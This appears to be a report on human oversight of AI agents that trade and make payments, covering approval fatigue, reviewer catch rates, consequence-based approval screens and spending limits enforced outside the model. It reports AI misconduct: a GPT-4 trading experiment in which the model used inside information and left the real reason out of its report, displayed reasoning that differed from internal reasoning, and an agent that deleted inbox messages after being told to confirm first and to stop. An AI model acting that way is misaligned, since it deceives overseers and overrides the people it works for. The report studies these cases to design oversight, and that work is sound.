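| Leverage | Price fall that triggers liquidation | Chance of liquidation within eight hours |
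|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | Close to zero |
| 10 | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 4% | 8% |
| 50 | 1% | 66% |

The calculation treats price moves as random and smooth. Sudden large falls are more common in real markets, so the figures for low leverage probably understate the risk. The chance rises steeply with leverage because a randomly moving price covers half the distance in about a quarter of the time.

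Liquidation also prevents the customer from waiting for the price to recover. If the price drops 5% at 3 a.m. and recovers by breakfast, a customer who hadn't borrowed can still sell without a loss. The customer with leverage of 20 has lost most of the $1,000 and no longer holds a position that could recover.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank was the agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. In August 2020 it intended to send them some interest but instead used its own money to pay off the whole $894 million loan (Insurance Journal, 2022). The trial court found that the three people who approved the transfer all believed the principal would stay inside the bank.

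Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi's botched $500M payment*. Ten others refused, arguing that Revlon owed them the money. Under New York's "discharge for value" rule, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt may keep it if they had no notice of the mistake.

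The lenders won at trial in February 2021, when the judge decided that they couldn't have been expected to know the transfer was an error. An appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022, holding that the lenders had reason to investigate. The law firm Alston & Bird (2022) points to a further ground, which is that the rule protects creditors only if the debt is already payable, and this debt wasn't due for another three years. In December 2022 the ten holdouts agreed to return $504 million, according to American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*.

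Citibank found the mistake within a day but needed 28 months to get an agreement to repay the rest. At an assumed interest rate of 2% a year, going without $504 million for that long costs more than $23 million, before any legal fees. Citibank was unusually well placed because it knew who had the money, could take them to court and could afford to wait. Its case would have been weaker if the loan had been due that week.

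### An AI agent's mistaken token transfer

The agent in the 2026 case was Lobstar Wilde, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw and had its own social media account and crypto wallet. Its developer, Nik Pash, describes the case in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had put about $50,000 in the wallet. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

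One morning in February, Pash found that the agent had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Restarting the agent erased its current conversation, so Pash told it to catch up by reading its old messages. Those messages restored its habit of giving tokens away, but not the information that it already owned a large holding.

Someone then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in Solana's cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought around $300 worth of its token and only then checked its balance. The wallet showed 52 million tokens. The agent assumed it had just bought all of them and sent them all.

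Accounts of the loss differ widely. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, gives $441,000. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values the tokens at $250,000 when they moved and over $420,000 later. According to Oramas, the recipient sold them for about $40,000 because there were so few buyers. That is 84% below their value at the time of the transfer, a much larger gap than in the invented pool above. The $40,000 is probably the best guide to what the agent could have raised by selling everything at once.

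Pash doesn't describe getting any tokens back. The wallet's balance recovered because the publicity set off a burst of trading in the token, and the agent earned a fee on each trade. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000. An ordinary customer who sends money to the wrong address can't expect the same luck.

### Whether trades count as irreversible

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can be "structurally insufficient" when those actions are irreversible. Their examples include sending e-mails to third parties, changing live databases and executing financial transactions. In such cases, they say, people need ways to intervene while the agent is working: prompts that ask for confirmation, undo functions where feasible, and adjustable limits on what the agent does alone.

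On this argument, reviewing an action afterwards is inadequate only if a risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't require a person to approve every irreversible action in advance. Few trading losses would pose such a risk, but the same reasoning applies to financial losses, because a reviewer who can no longer change anything can only record what happened.

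Financial transactions fit less clearly on the list as a single item. A customer who buys an asset by mistake can usually sell it, but one who sends a payment by mistake receives nothing in return, or at best a claim against whoever got the money. A mistaken purchase of a large company's stock is therefore closer to an unsent e-mail than to the transfer Lobstar Wilde made.

An offsetting trade doesn't restore everything. If an agent wrongly sells a fund that the customer has held for years, the sale may trigger a tax bill, and buying the fund back doesn't cancel that bill. A $2,000 gain taxed at 15% would add $300 to the cost of the reversal.

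It is more useful to ask how much reversing an action will cost by the time someone reviews it than whether it can be reversed. For a person who checks the account once a day, undoing the mistaken stock purchase would typically cost up to about $150. Undoing the token purchase would cost more than $3,000 if the token's price has also fallen by a typical amount. With a $10,000 blockchain transfer to a stranger, the customer would probably lose the full $10,000. Daily review is good enough for the stock, provided the customer hasn't borrowed to buy it.

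### Delays that leave time to undo

Some systems keep an action reversible by delaying it. UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to hold one for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. US brokers can initially hold a suspicious withdrawal or trade for 15 business days if they believe someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over.

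On a blockchain, a time lock does a similar job. This code accepts a transfer request, waits for a set period, such as 48 hours, and then sends the money. The owner can cancel the transfer during that period. The wait has to be enforced by software the agent can't change, because the language model may not follow an instruction to wait.

Delaying payments costs money even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 payments a year and a day's delay costs $5 per payment in interest and annoyed suppliers. Holding every payment for a day would cost $5,000 a year, while holding only the 20 that are unusually large or go to new recipients would cost $100 and probably cover most of the money at risk. Lobstar Wilde's usual gifts were a few hundred dollars, so a hold on transfers above $1,000 would have let those through and caught the large one, though Pash would still have had to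 review it before the hold expired.

Nannini and colleagues suggest limiting the disruption further by pausing only the steps that depend on the held action. An agent waiting for approval to pay one supplier can keep checking other invoices. When the approval comes, the software should recheck the waiting steps against current information, because a price or balance may have changed.

A trade on a short-lived signal loses its profit if it is delayed long enough for a person to review it. Delays can also hold up repairs. In September 2021 a faulty update caused Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, to start giving away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Its developers soon knew about the fault, but every change to the service, including the repair, had to go through a process lasting about a week. A firm can avoid this problem by delaying only the actions that move assets out and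 letting a stop take effect immediately.

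## Judging whether the reviewer really reviews

Holding a payment for review helps only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops, so someone who refuses seven of ten harmful trades has a catch rate of 70%. A firm can't calculate this rate from its approval log, because the log doesn't show which approved trades a careful person would have refused.

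### How attention fails

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when software asks a person to approve too many actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that an agent stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents were describing their own habits, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

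Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 93% of the prompts were harmless, a user who read every prompt would approve the same share.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

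People become less vigilant when they watch for something rare. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each half-hour after that. A person who supervises a trading agent that rarely goes wrong has much the same job.

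People also lose the skill to judge what they see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They also review research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

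Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue but doesn't solve the other problems. A reviewer who has seen five sensible trades a day for a year has plenty of time to read the next one, but little reason to expect anything wrong with it.

### Evidence from coding agents

Most of the recent evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from software work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. Some reports fall into both groups.

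These counts show how review fails but not how often it works, because people rarely file a report when they read a prompt, refuse it and avoid a problem. For example, a request to run a file named setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Similarly, a customer who approves "rebalance to the model portfolio" without a list of trades permits whatever trades the rebalancing involves.

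It isn't obvious whether trades are easier to review than computer commands. An order is short and has a standard form, so a reviewer can more easily compare its size and price with a written limit, but the price may move while the reviewer reads. The finance literature offers little help so far. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found five studies that link an order to the reasons or permission behind it, only one of which also records the human approvals.

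### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as something that software can use up. In the simulation, a program gives each action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every harmful action until the number of requests exceeds their capacity, and then gets worse with each one:

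chance of catching a harmful request = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), for n above C

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th request, catches 60% of harmful requests at the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this on 125 actions, weighted towards hard cases, and varied the score at which the program asked for review.

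| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Harmful actions that get through at that setting | Harmful actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. Turan points out that this follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. Nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. The levels in the table also mean little for finance, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, and a trading agent that was wrong that often would soon be withdrawn.

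Long queues also help attackers, because a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful request. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the program sent 88% of routine actions for review, a harmful action had a 40% chance of approval with only 50 routine actions. When the program sent only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer caught the harmful one until there were about 100 routine actions.

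Suppose one reviewer checks 500 requests a day at ten seconds each, which takes 83 minutes, and another checks five at ten minutes each, which takes 50. Each has a capacity of 25 in the model, which recovers overnight, and one harmful action arrives at a random point in the day. Turan's formula gives the first reviewer a 27% chance of catching it and the second a 100% chance, provided the action is among the five requests that reviewer sees.

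The argument for shorter queues depends mostly on that proviso. The short queue is safer if the rule that picks the five requests includes the harmful action more than 27% of the time. A rule that picked five of the 500 at random would include it 1% of the time, and the tired reviewer would do far better.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Citigroup trader who made the mistaken share sale of May 2022, described earlier, overrode hundreds of warnings in the process. No language model was involved. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, adds detail on the warnings.

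The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the order form's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the software prepared a sale of $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but looked at only one figure. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

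At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. One of the warnings concerned the total value of the sale, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software couldn't find that value. A second box then showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

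The people monitoring the orders did no better. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

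The trader found the mistake at 09:07 on a separate screen that displayed the desk's overall risk. It showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million on the $1.4 billion of shares sold by then. The PRA and FCA fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, including £33.9 million from the PRA, after each regulator took off 30% because the firm settled.

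At two seconds each, reading all 711 warnings would have taken about 24 minutes, so it's hardly surprising that the trader didn't. The second box is more troubling because it was short and contained the one number that mattered. Perhaps the trader no longer expected a warning box to contain anything useful. The trader caught the error by comparing a figure already in mind with a screen that didn't depend on the faulty form. An agent's reviewer can do the same by working out roughly what the trade should look like before opening the agent's proposal.

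### Approval screens that show consequences

An approval screen usually describes the next step but not its consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an accounting example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing on the screen shows that the agent is about to break the instruction.

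They tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The requests covered email and calendars, shared documents, and procurement, which is the closest of the three to finance.

| What the screen displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
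| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by another 8 points, but the adjusted 95% interval runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4, so the rearrangement may have made no difference. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

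Given these results, Turan's model seems too optimistic. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every harmful request, but people who judged only a dozen requests approved between a quarter and a half of the harmful ones. They were also expecting harmful requests, since half of the requests were harmful. The timings suggest that ten seconds is far too short for a proper review. At 33 seconds each, 500 requests would take more than four and a half hours.

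For trading, the same approach would replace "Sell 500 shares. Approve?" with a prompt like "This is today's 31st sale. Together, the sales would cut the holding from $400,000 to $90,000. Your instruction was to keep at least $300,000." In the invented case at the start of this report, the clerk who approved a long series of ordinary-looking sales overnight had no such total.

Citigroup's software couldn't have displayed this kind of mismatch because it had no separate record of what the trader intended. The software around an agent often has such a record in the customer's original instruction.

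The statement has to come from software that records what the agent did, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will also summarise it wrongly. Even independent software misses some violations. In a separate test, the monitor behind the consequence screen detected 89% of 120, and a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest.

### When the agent's reasons mislead

Many products display the agent's reasons next to its proposal, which encourages the reviewer to judge the trade by how sensible the reasons sound. Ren and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Researchers had the model act as a trader, put it under pressure and let it see inside information. In most runs the model traded on that information, and it usually left the real reason out of its report to the manager. Forbidding illegal trading in the strongest terms brought the rate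 of insider trading close to zero but didn't eliminate it.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a current model would do the same. Later work has found the gap between reasons and actions in other forms. In Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, a model's stated confidence didn't correspond to its results. In one test there, a model's displayed reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. A study of financial classification tasks found that models' accounts of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that had driven their answers.

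Honest reasons don't guarantee good conduct either. In a 2026 study of competing language models that set prices, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

An agent can mislead a reviewer without hiding anything. If it has misread a price feed, it will give a clear explanation based on the wrong price. Asking it to decide again isn't a dependable check, because it may repeat the same mistake. Even a different answer may only reflect inconsistency, since leading models in one set of finance tests repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

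The reviewer therefore needs evidence that the agent can't change. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent buys shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA because of a headline that someone has altered. The agent's explanation follows from the headline. But a reviewer who checks the original news feed won't find that headline, and the broker's statement lists 2,800 shares where the agent's records list 3,000. Each check takes about a minute, and the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether NVIDIA is a good investment.

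### Whether overrides improve results

A reviewer who reads carefully can still make results worse by refusing good trades. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades a year. Ten are harmful and would lose $1,000 each, and the other 990 would earn $100 each. A reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful trades saves $7,000. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of the good trades, the lost earnings are about $5,000, and the review is worth about $2,000 before the cost of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer refuses 10%, the lost earnings are $9,900, and the customer would be better off without the review.

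*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a theoretical paper, identifies two situations in which a person's adjustment can improve a forecast: the algorithm is deficient, or the person has important information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a customer about to buy a house knows they will need cash in March, but an agent with access only to the brokerage account doesn't have that information.

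*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which people made the right decision about 70% of the time on their own and 76% with an algorithm that predicted outcomes. They did no better with that algorithm than if they had always followed it. With algorithms designed to complement a person's judgement, people tended to do better by departing from the recommendation. This suggests that whether an override helps depends partly on what the software gives the reviewer.

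Sean Cao and colleagues built a model that predicted stock returns better than most professional analysts, but combining the model with the analysts' forecasts improved the results further and avoided many extreme errors. The analysts did best on companies in financial distress or with hard-to-value assets such as patents, where knowledge of the business matters more than the volume of data.

In the unfavourable case, the US fund manager Joel Greenblatt let retail customers either automatically follow his formula for picking cheap, profitable companies or choose from its list themselves. In a 2012 article for Morningstar, he reported that the automatic accounts had gained 84.1% over two years, against 59.4% for customers who made their own choices. Those customers tended to sell after a fall and to avoid companies with bad news, some of which became the biggest winners. The gap probably overstates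 the harm from their choices, because Greenblatt was selling the automatic service and customers chose which group to join.

None of these studies tested a trader who overrules a language-model agent, but together they support a narrow kind of override. A reviewer has good reason to refuse a trade that breaks the instruction, relies on a factual error or conflicts with information the agent couldn't access. A feeling that the price will fall is a much weaker reason, especially if the customer chose the agent to avoid acting on such feelings.

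### Testing the reviewer with false orders

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to put false orders in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer stops. Software outside the language model has to mark each false order and block it from the market even if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer should know that these tests happen but shouldn't be able to tell a false order from a real one.

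Each false order should break a written rule, such as a position limit or the customer's instruction, because people disagree about what is risky. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe and the cautious one 45. A test based on such judgements would partly measure whether the reviewer shares the tester's tolerance for risk.

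The mistakes in the test should resemble those the agent could make. One order might have an extra zero, and another might sell when the customer asked to buy. Some should look normal on their own and cause harm only in combination with earlier orders, since a test made up of obvious typing errors will make the reviewer look better than they are. The mistakes should also arrive at different times of day and at different points in the queue. If the reviewer catches most of the early ones and few of the late ones, fatigue is the likely cause.

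A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 false orders has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the agent proposes 50 harmful orders a year, the reviewer would miss about 16 at the low end of that range and almost none at the high end.

| False orders caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
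| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of 83%.

The reviewers with the lightest workload are the hardest to test. Someone who sees 500 requests a day can receive 20 false orders in a week without much change to the work. For someone who sees five a day, one false order a week is 4% of the queue, and it takes 20 weeks to reach 20. Pooling several reviewers' results gives an answer sooner, but a good average can hide one person who approves everything. Adding more false orders also speeds up the test, but it teaches the reviewer to expect them, so the measured catch rate will be higher than on an ordinary day.

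A test also has to count the legitimate orders that the reviewer refuses, because someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who had the consequence screen stopped 76% of harmful requests and refused 14% of legitimate ones. If those rates held in a queue of 500 requests, one of them harmful, the reviewer would refuse about 70 legitimate requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one. A person who rarely meets a harmful request would probably refuse fewer of both kinds, which is a good reason to run the test on the firm's own queue instead of relying on a catch rate from an experiment.

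## Choosing which actions need consent in advance

A short review queue helps only if the harmful action reaches it, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions need a person's consent. That decision also determines how much the agent can do when nobody is available.

### Five forms of authorisation

The forms in this table run from the strictest to the loosest.

| Form | What it prevents | What the agent gives up | How it fails |
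|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | Any order the person recognises as wrong | Acting while the person is asleep or busy | The person stops reading |
| Approval above a threshold | Large single mistakes | Placing large orders alone | Small orders add up to a large one |
| Approval of a plan | Trades that look harmless only one at a time | Departing from the approved list | Prices move, or the plan is too vague to limit anything |
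| Standing mandate with limits | Anything outside the limits | Acting outside the limits | A case arises that the customer didn't foresee |
| Notice after the fact | At best, a repeat of the mistake | Nothing | The person reads it too late, or can't reverse the trade |

If a customer must approve every order, an agent that spots a bargain at 3 a.m. has to wait for the customer to wake up. Each request also adds to approval fatigue, so this rule, though the strictest, may not catch the most mistakes.

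A customer can approve a set of trades together as a plan. In the earlier rebalancing example, the customer would see the $6,000 sale of the share fund next to the $6,000 purchase of the bond fund, and could check that they lead to the intended 60/40 split. The approval should name the assets, the amounts, a price range and an expiry time, and software should enforce these terms. Otherwise the agent could carry out Monday's plan on Friday at very different prices.

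"Buy up to $200 a week of these three funds and never borrow" is a fairly tight standing mandate. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that once an agent trades on its own, the critical decision shifts from the trade to the design of the guardrails, thresholds and escalation rules. Even a well-designed mandate can go out of date. If the customer loses their job, the agent will keep buying until someone changes the mandate. An expiry date, for instance after 90 days, at least makes the customer review it.

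Notice after a trade isn't really consent, though it can be enough for trades that are cheap to reverse. But a customer who is notified only that the agent bought 40 shares can't tell whether the purchase was within the mandate. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a later review may need, including the agent's inputs, the model version and the mandate check behind each order. None of the studies they surveyed records enough to reconstruct a single decision.

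A customer can mix these forms. For example, routine fund purchases could run under a mandate, while the first purchase of any new asset needs approval. Gong argues for widening the set of actions people can safely delegate rather than giving the agent as much freedom as possible.

### What a threshold lets through

Suppose an agent places 30 orders of up to $500, eight of between $500 and $5,000, and two larger ones on a busy day. The table shows how different thresholds would affect the customer. The last column is based on the 33 seconds people took per decision with the best approval screen in the experiment described earlier.

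| Orders that need approval | Requests a day | Most the agent can trade unreviewed | Time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $5,000 | 2 | $55,000 | About 1 minute |
| Above $500 | 10 | $15,000 | About 5½ minutes |
| All | 40 | $0 | 22 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $500 adds eight requests and reduces the unreviewed total by $40,000, or $5,000 per request. Reviewing orders under $500 as well adds 30 more requests and reduces the total by another $15,000, or $500 per request. A $500 threshold looks reasonable for this agent.

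The right threshold also depends on how much the action would cost to reverse. Payments to new recipients need approval at a much lower amount than purchases of a large company's shares, and perhaps at any amount.

A threshold applies to each order separately, so the $15,000 figure holds only while the agent keeps to its usual 30 small orders. An agent stuck in a loop that buys $500 of shares every minute would place 390 orders in a US trading day. If the account held enough money, the agent would spend $195,000 without asking for approval. Even without a fault, an agent can make a large purchase without approval by splitting it into small orders.

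The customer therefore needs a cumulative daily cap as well. With a cap of $15,000 on unreviewed orders, the loop would stop after 30 orders, about half an hour in, and the agent's normal small orders would still fit under the cap. The software can refuse orders beyond the cap or send them for approval.

The cap should add purchases and sales together. If the software subtracts sales from purchases, an agent that buys and sells the same shares all day stays near zero while paying the spread each time. A rolling 24-hour window prevents an agent trading cryptocurrency from using the whole cap at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later, which it could do if the cap reset at midnight.

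A daily cap of $15,000 still allows $75,000 in transfers over a five-day week. Circle, which issues dollar-linked tokens and provides wallets for agents, requires customers who set transfer limits to set them per transaction, per day, per week and per month.

### Why a limit has to sit outside the model

A customer can write "never spend more than $500 a day" in the agent's instructions, and the agent may well obey it most of the time. But the language model bases its next step on all of its input, including news and prices, not only on that sentence. It may lose track of what it has spent, or follow later text that contradicts the limit. A restart can also erase information the agent had, as happened before Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens.

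In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and continued when told to stop. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, warns customers that its servers don't enforce a research budget given to an agent as an instruction.

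*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a design in which the language model can only suggest an action, by filling in a structured proposal such as "buy $400 of fund A for account B". Separate software with fixed rules checks the proposal against the customer's mandate, the current limits and any required approvals. If everything matches, the software issues a signed permission that covers exactly that proposal, works only once and expires at a set time.

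The part of the system that sends the order then checks the permission again. If the amount has changed from $400 to $4,000 in the meantime, the permission no longer matches and the order isn't sent. When the software can't confirm something important, such as whether the mandate is still in force, it refuses the order or passes the question to a person. The model can attach its reasons, but they don't affect the decision.

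Gong and colleagues tried a prototype on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. In 36 of them, the system should have refused, for example because the amount was too large or the mandate had expired. A version with no independent check let all 36 through. A version that checked each action, but didn't tie the later order to what it had checked, let 20 through. The full design stopped all 36, and every version accepted the eight legitimate cases. (The other four cases dealt with suppliers that failed to deliver a service.)

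The prototype shows that the mechanism works as intended, but this was almost certain once the checks were in place. The test didn't use a live language model, so it doesn't measure how often a real agent ignores its instructions or how well the design would work in a firm.

The design also doesn't check whether a trade is good. If the mandate allows fund A, the software will let the agent buy it even when the agent's reasons are false. The agent must also have no other way to trade. If it has the customer's broker password, it could log in and trade without the software's permission.

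*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) also distinguishes information from permission. A statement can be relevant and true without authorising anything. For example, an agent that correctly infers from a customer's emails that they are worried about a market crash still doesn't have permission to sell their shares.

Some commercial products already work this way. Fireblocks provides digital-asset wallets to firms, and its guide *x402 agent spending controls* states that the company's payment agent has no spending limit of its own. Separate policy rules set the limits, and the agent can never spend more than its wallet holds.

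Limits written in plain words are harder to enforce than limits written in numbers. Ordinary code can compare an order's value with $500, but applying a limit written in words requires judging which actions it covers. Yan had a language model read the descriptions of 120 software tools and sort them by what they could do, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and stopped 4% that they should have let through.

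### How Robinhood and Coinbase handle consent

Robinhood's main protection is to keep the agent's money separate. When Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to agents on 27 May, it gave a dedicated account to each customer who signed up. The agent can trade only with the money the customer deposits there. If a customer deposits $1,000 and the agent can only buy assets outright, the customer can lose at most $1,000. A connected agent can still read the balances, positions and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

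Whether the agent asks before trading depends on how the customer set it up. Robinhood said at launch that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent has separate tools for simulating and placing orders, and it can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

The approval default described at the start applies to the agents Robinhood offers in its own app. For outside agents, such as a customer's own Claude or ChatGPT, Robinhood was still introducing trade approvals as of November 2026, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. Customers who don't have that feature yet can still tell their agent to ask before trading, but that limit exists only in the prompt.

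After a trade, Robinhood sends a notification and updates a live feed of the agent's activity. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. The launch statement describes this as a way to pause trading and doesn't mention orders already waiting in the market, so a customer who disconnects should also check for open orders. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

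The company is less strict about purchases, even though they are often harder to reverse than trades. Customers can give an agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only they control, but they have to opt in if they want to approve each purchase.

Coinbase relies more on limits. When it launched its service for agents in June 2026, it compared using it to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, but it had only promised limits on trade size at that point. Customers can now set a maximum per order and a maximum per rolling 24 hours. Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order against both limits, which the agent can read but can't change. Agents have no tool for withdrawing money from Coinbase, except for payments of up to $5 each to approved data providers.

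These limits have some gaps:

- A customer who never sets a limit has no cap at all.
- The limits don't cover closing a position, so an agent that wrongly closed a large futures position wouldn't run into them.
- Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so a market order can end up costing more than the limit.
- Each data payment has a cap, but the $5 ceiling doesn't limit how many payments an agent makes.

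A limit of zero pauses all agent orders. A customer who wants to use a zero limit as a kill switch should test whether the agent can still sell, because closing positions is exempt.

Whether a Coinbase customer is asked to approve an order depends on which AI assistant they use and how they connect it. In Coinbase's own tests, Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one turn. Coinbase shows a confirmation card before each order if the customer uses the official ChatGPT plugin, but not if they link ChatGPT through a custom connection. The spending limits apply either way, so they are the more dependable control for customers who have set them.

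### Why professional desks keep the approval step

Professional traders mostly work at the strict end of the range. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a November article for Risk.net, reported that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have a vested interest in that forecast, but other reports broadly support it. A week later, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production.

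Finadium's *Evident*, which summarizes an earlier brief by the research firm Evident, explains some of the reluctance. Banks such as BNY and Capital One kept people in the loop at every step, even in tools they described as agentic. One executive said the risk team was already struggling to stop staff from accidentally letting AI too close to clients' money.

A-Team Insight, a financial technology publisher, describes a common division of work in which conventional engines with predictable rules make the high-stakes trading decisions. Agents in a layer above them watch for risks and recommend changes that a person can accept or refuse. This resembles the design by Gong and colleagues, except that here a person as well as software stands between the agent and the order.

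Professional desks also trade with other people's money. *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026) reports that senior bond traders at a Boston summit said their obligations to clients must determine how far they automate. A retail customer who gives an agent $1,000 has no such obligations.

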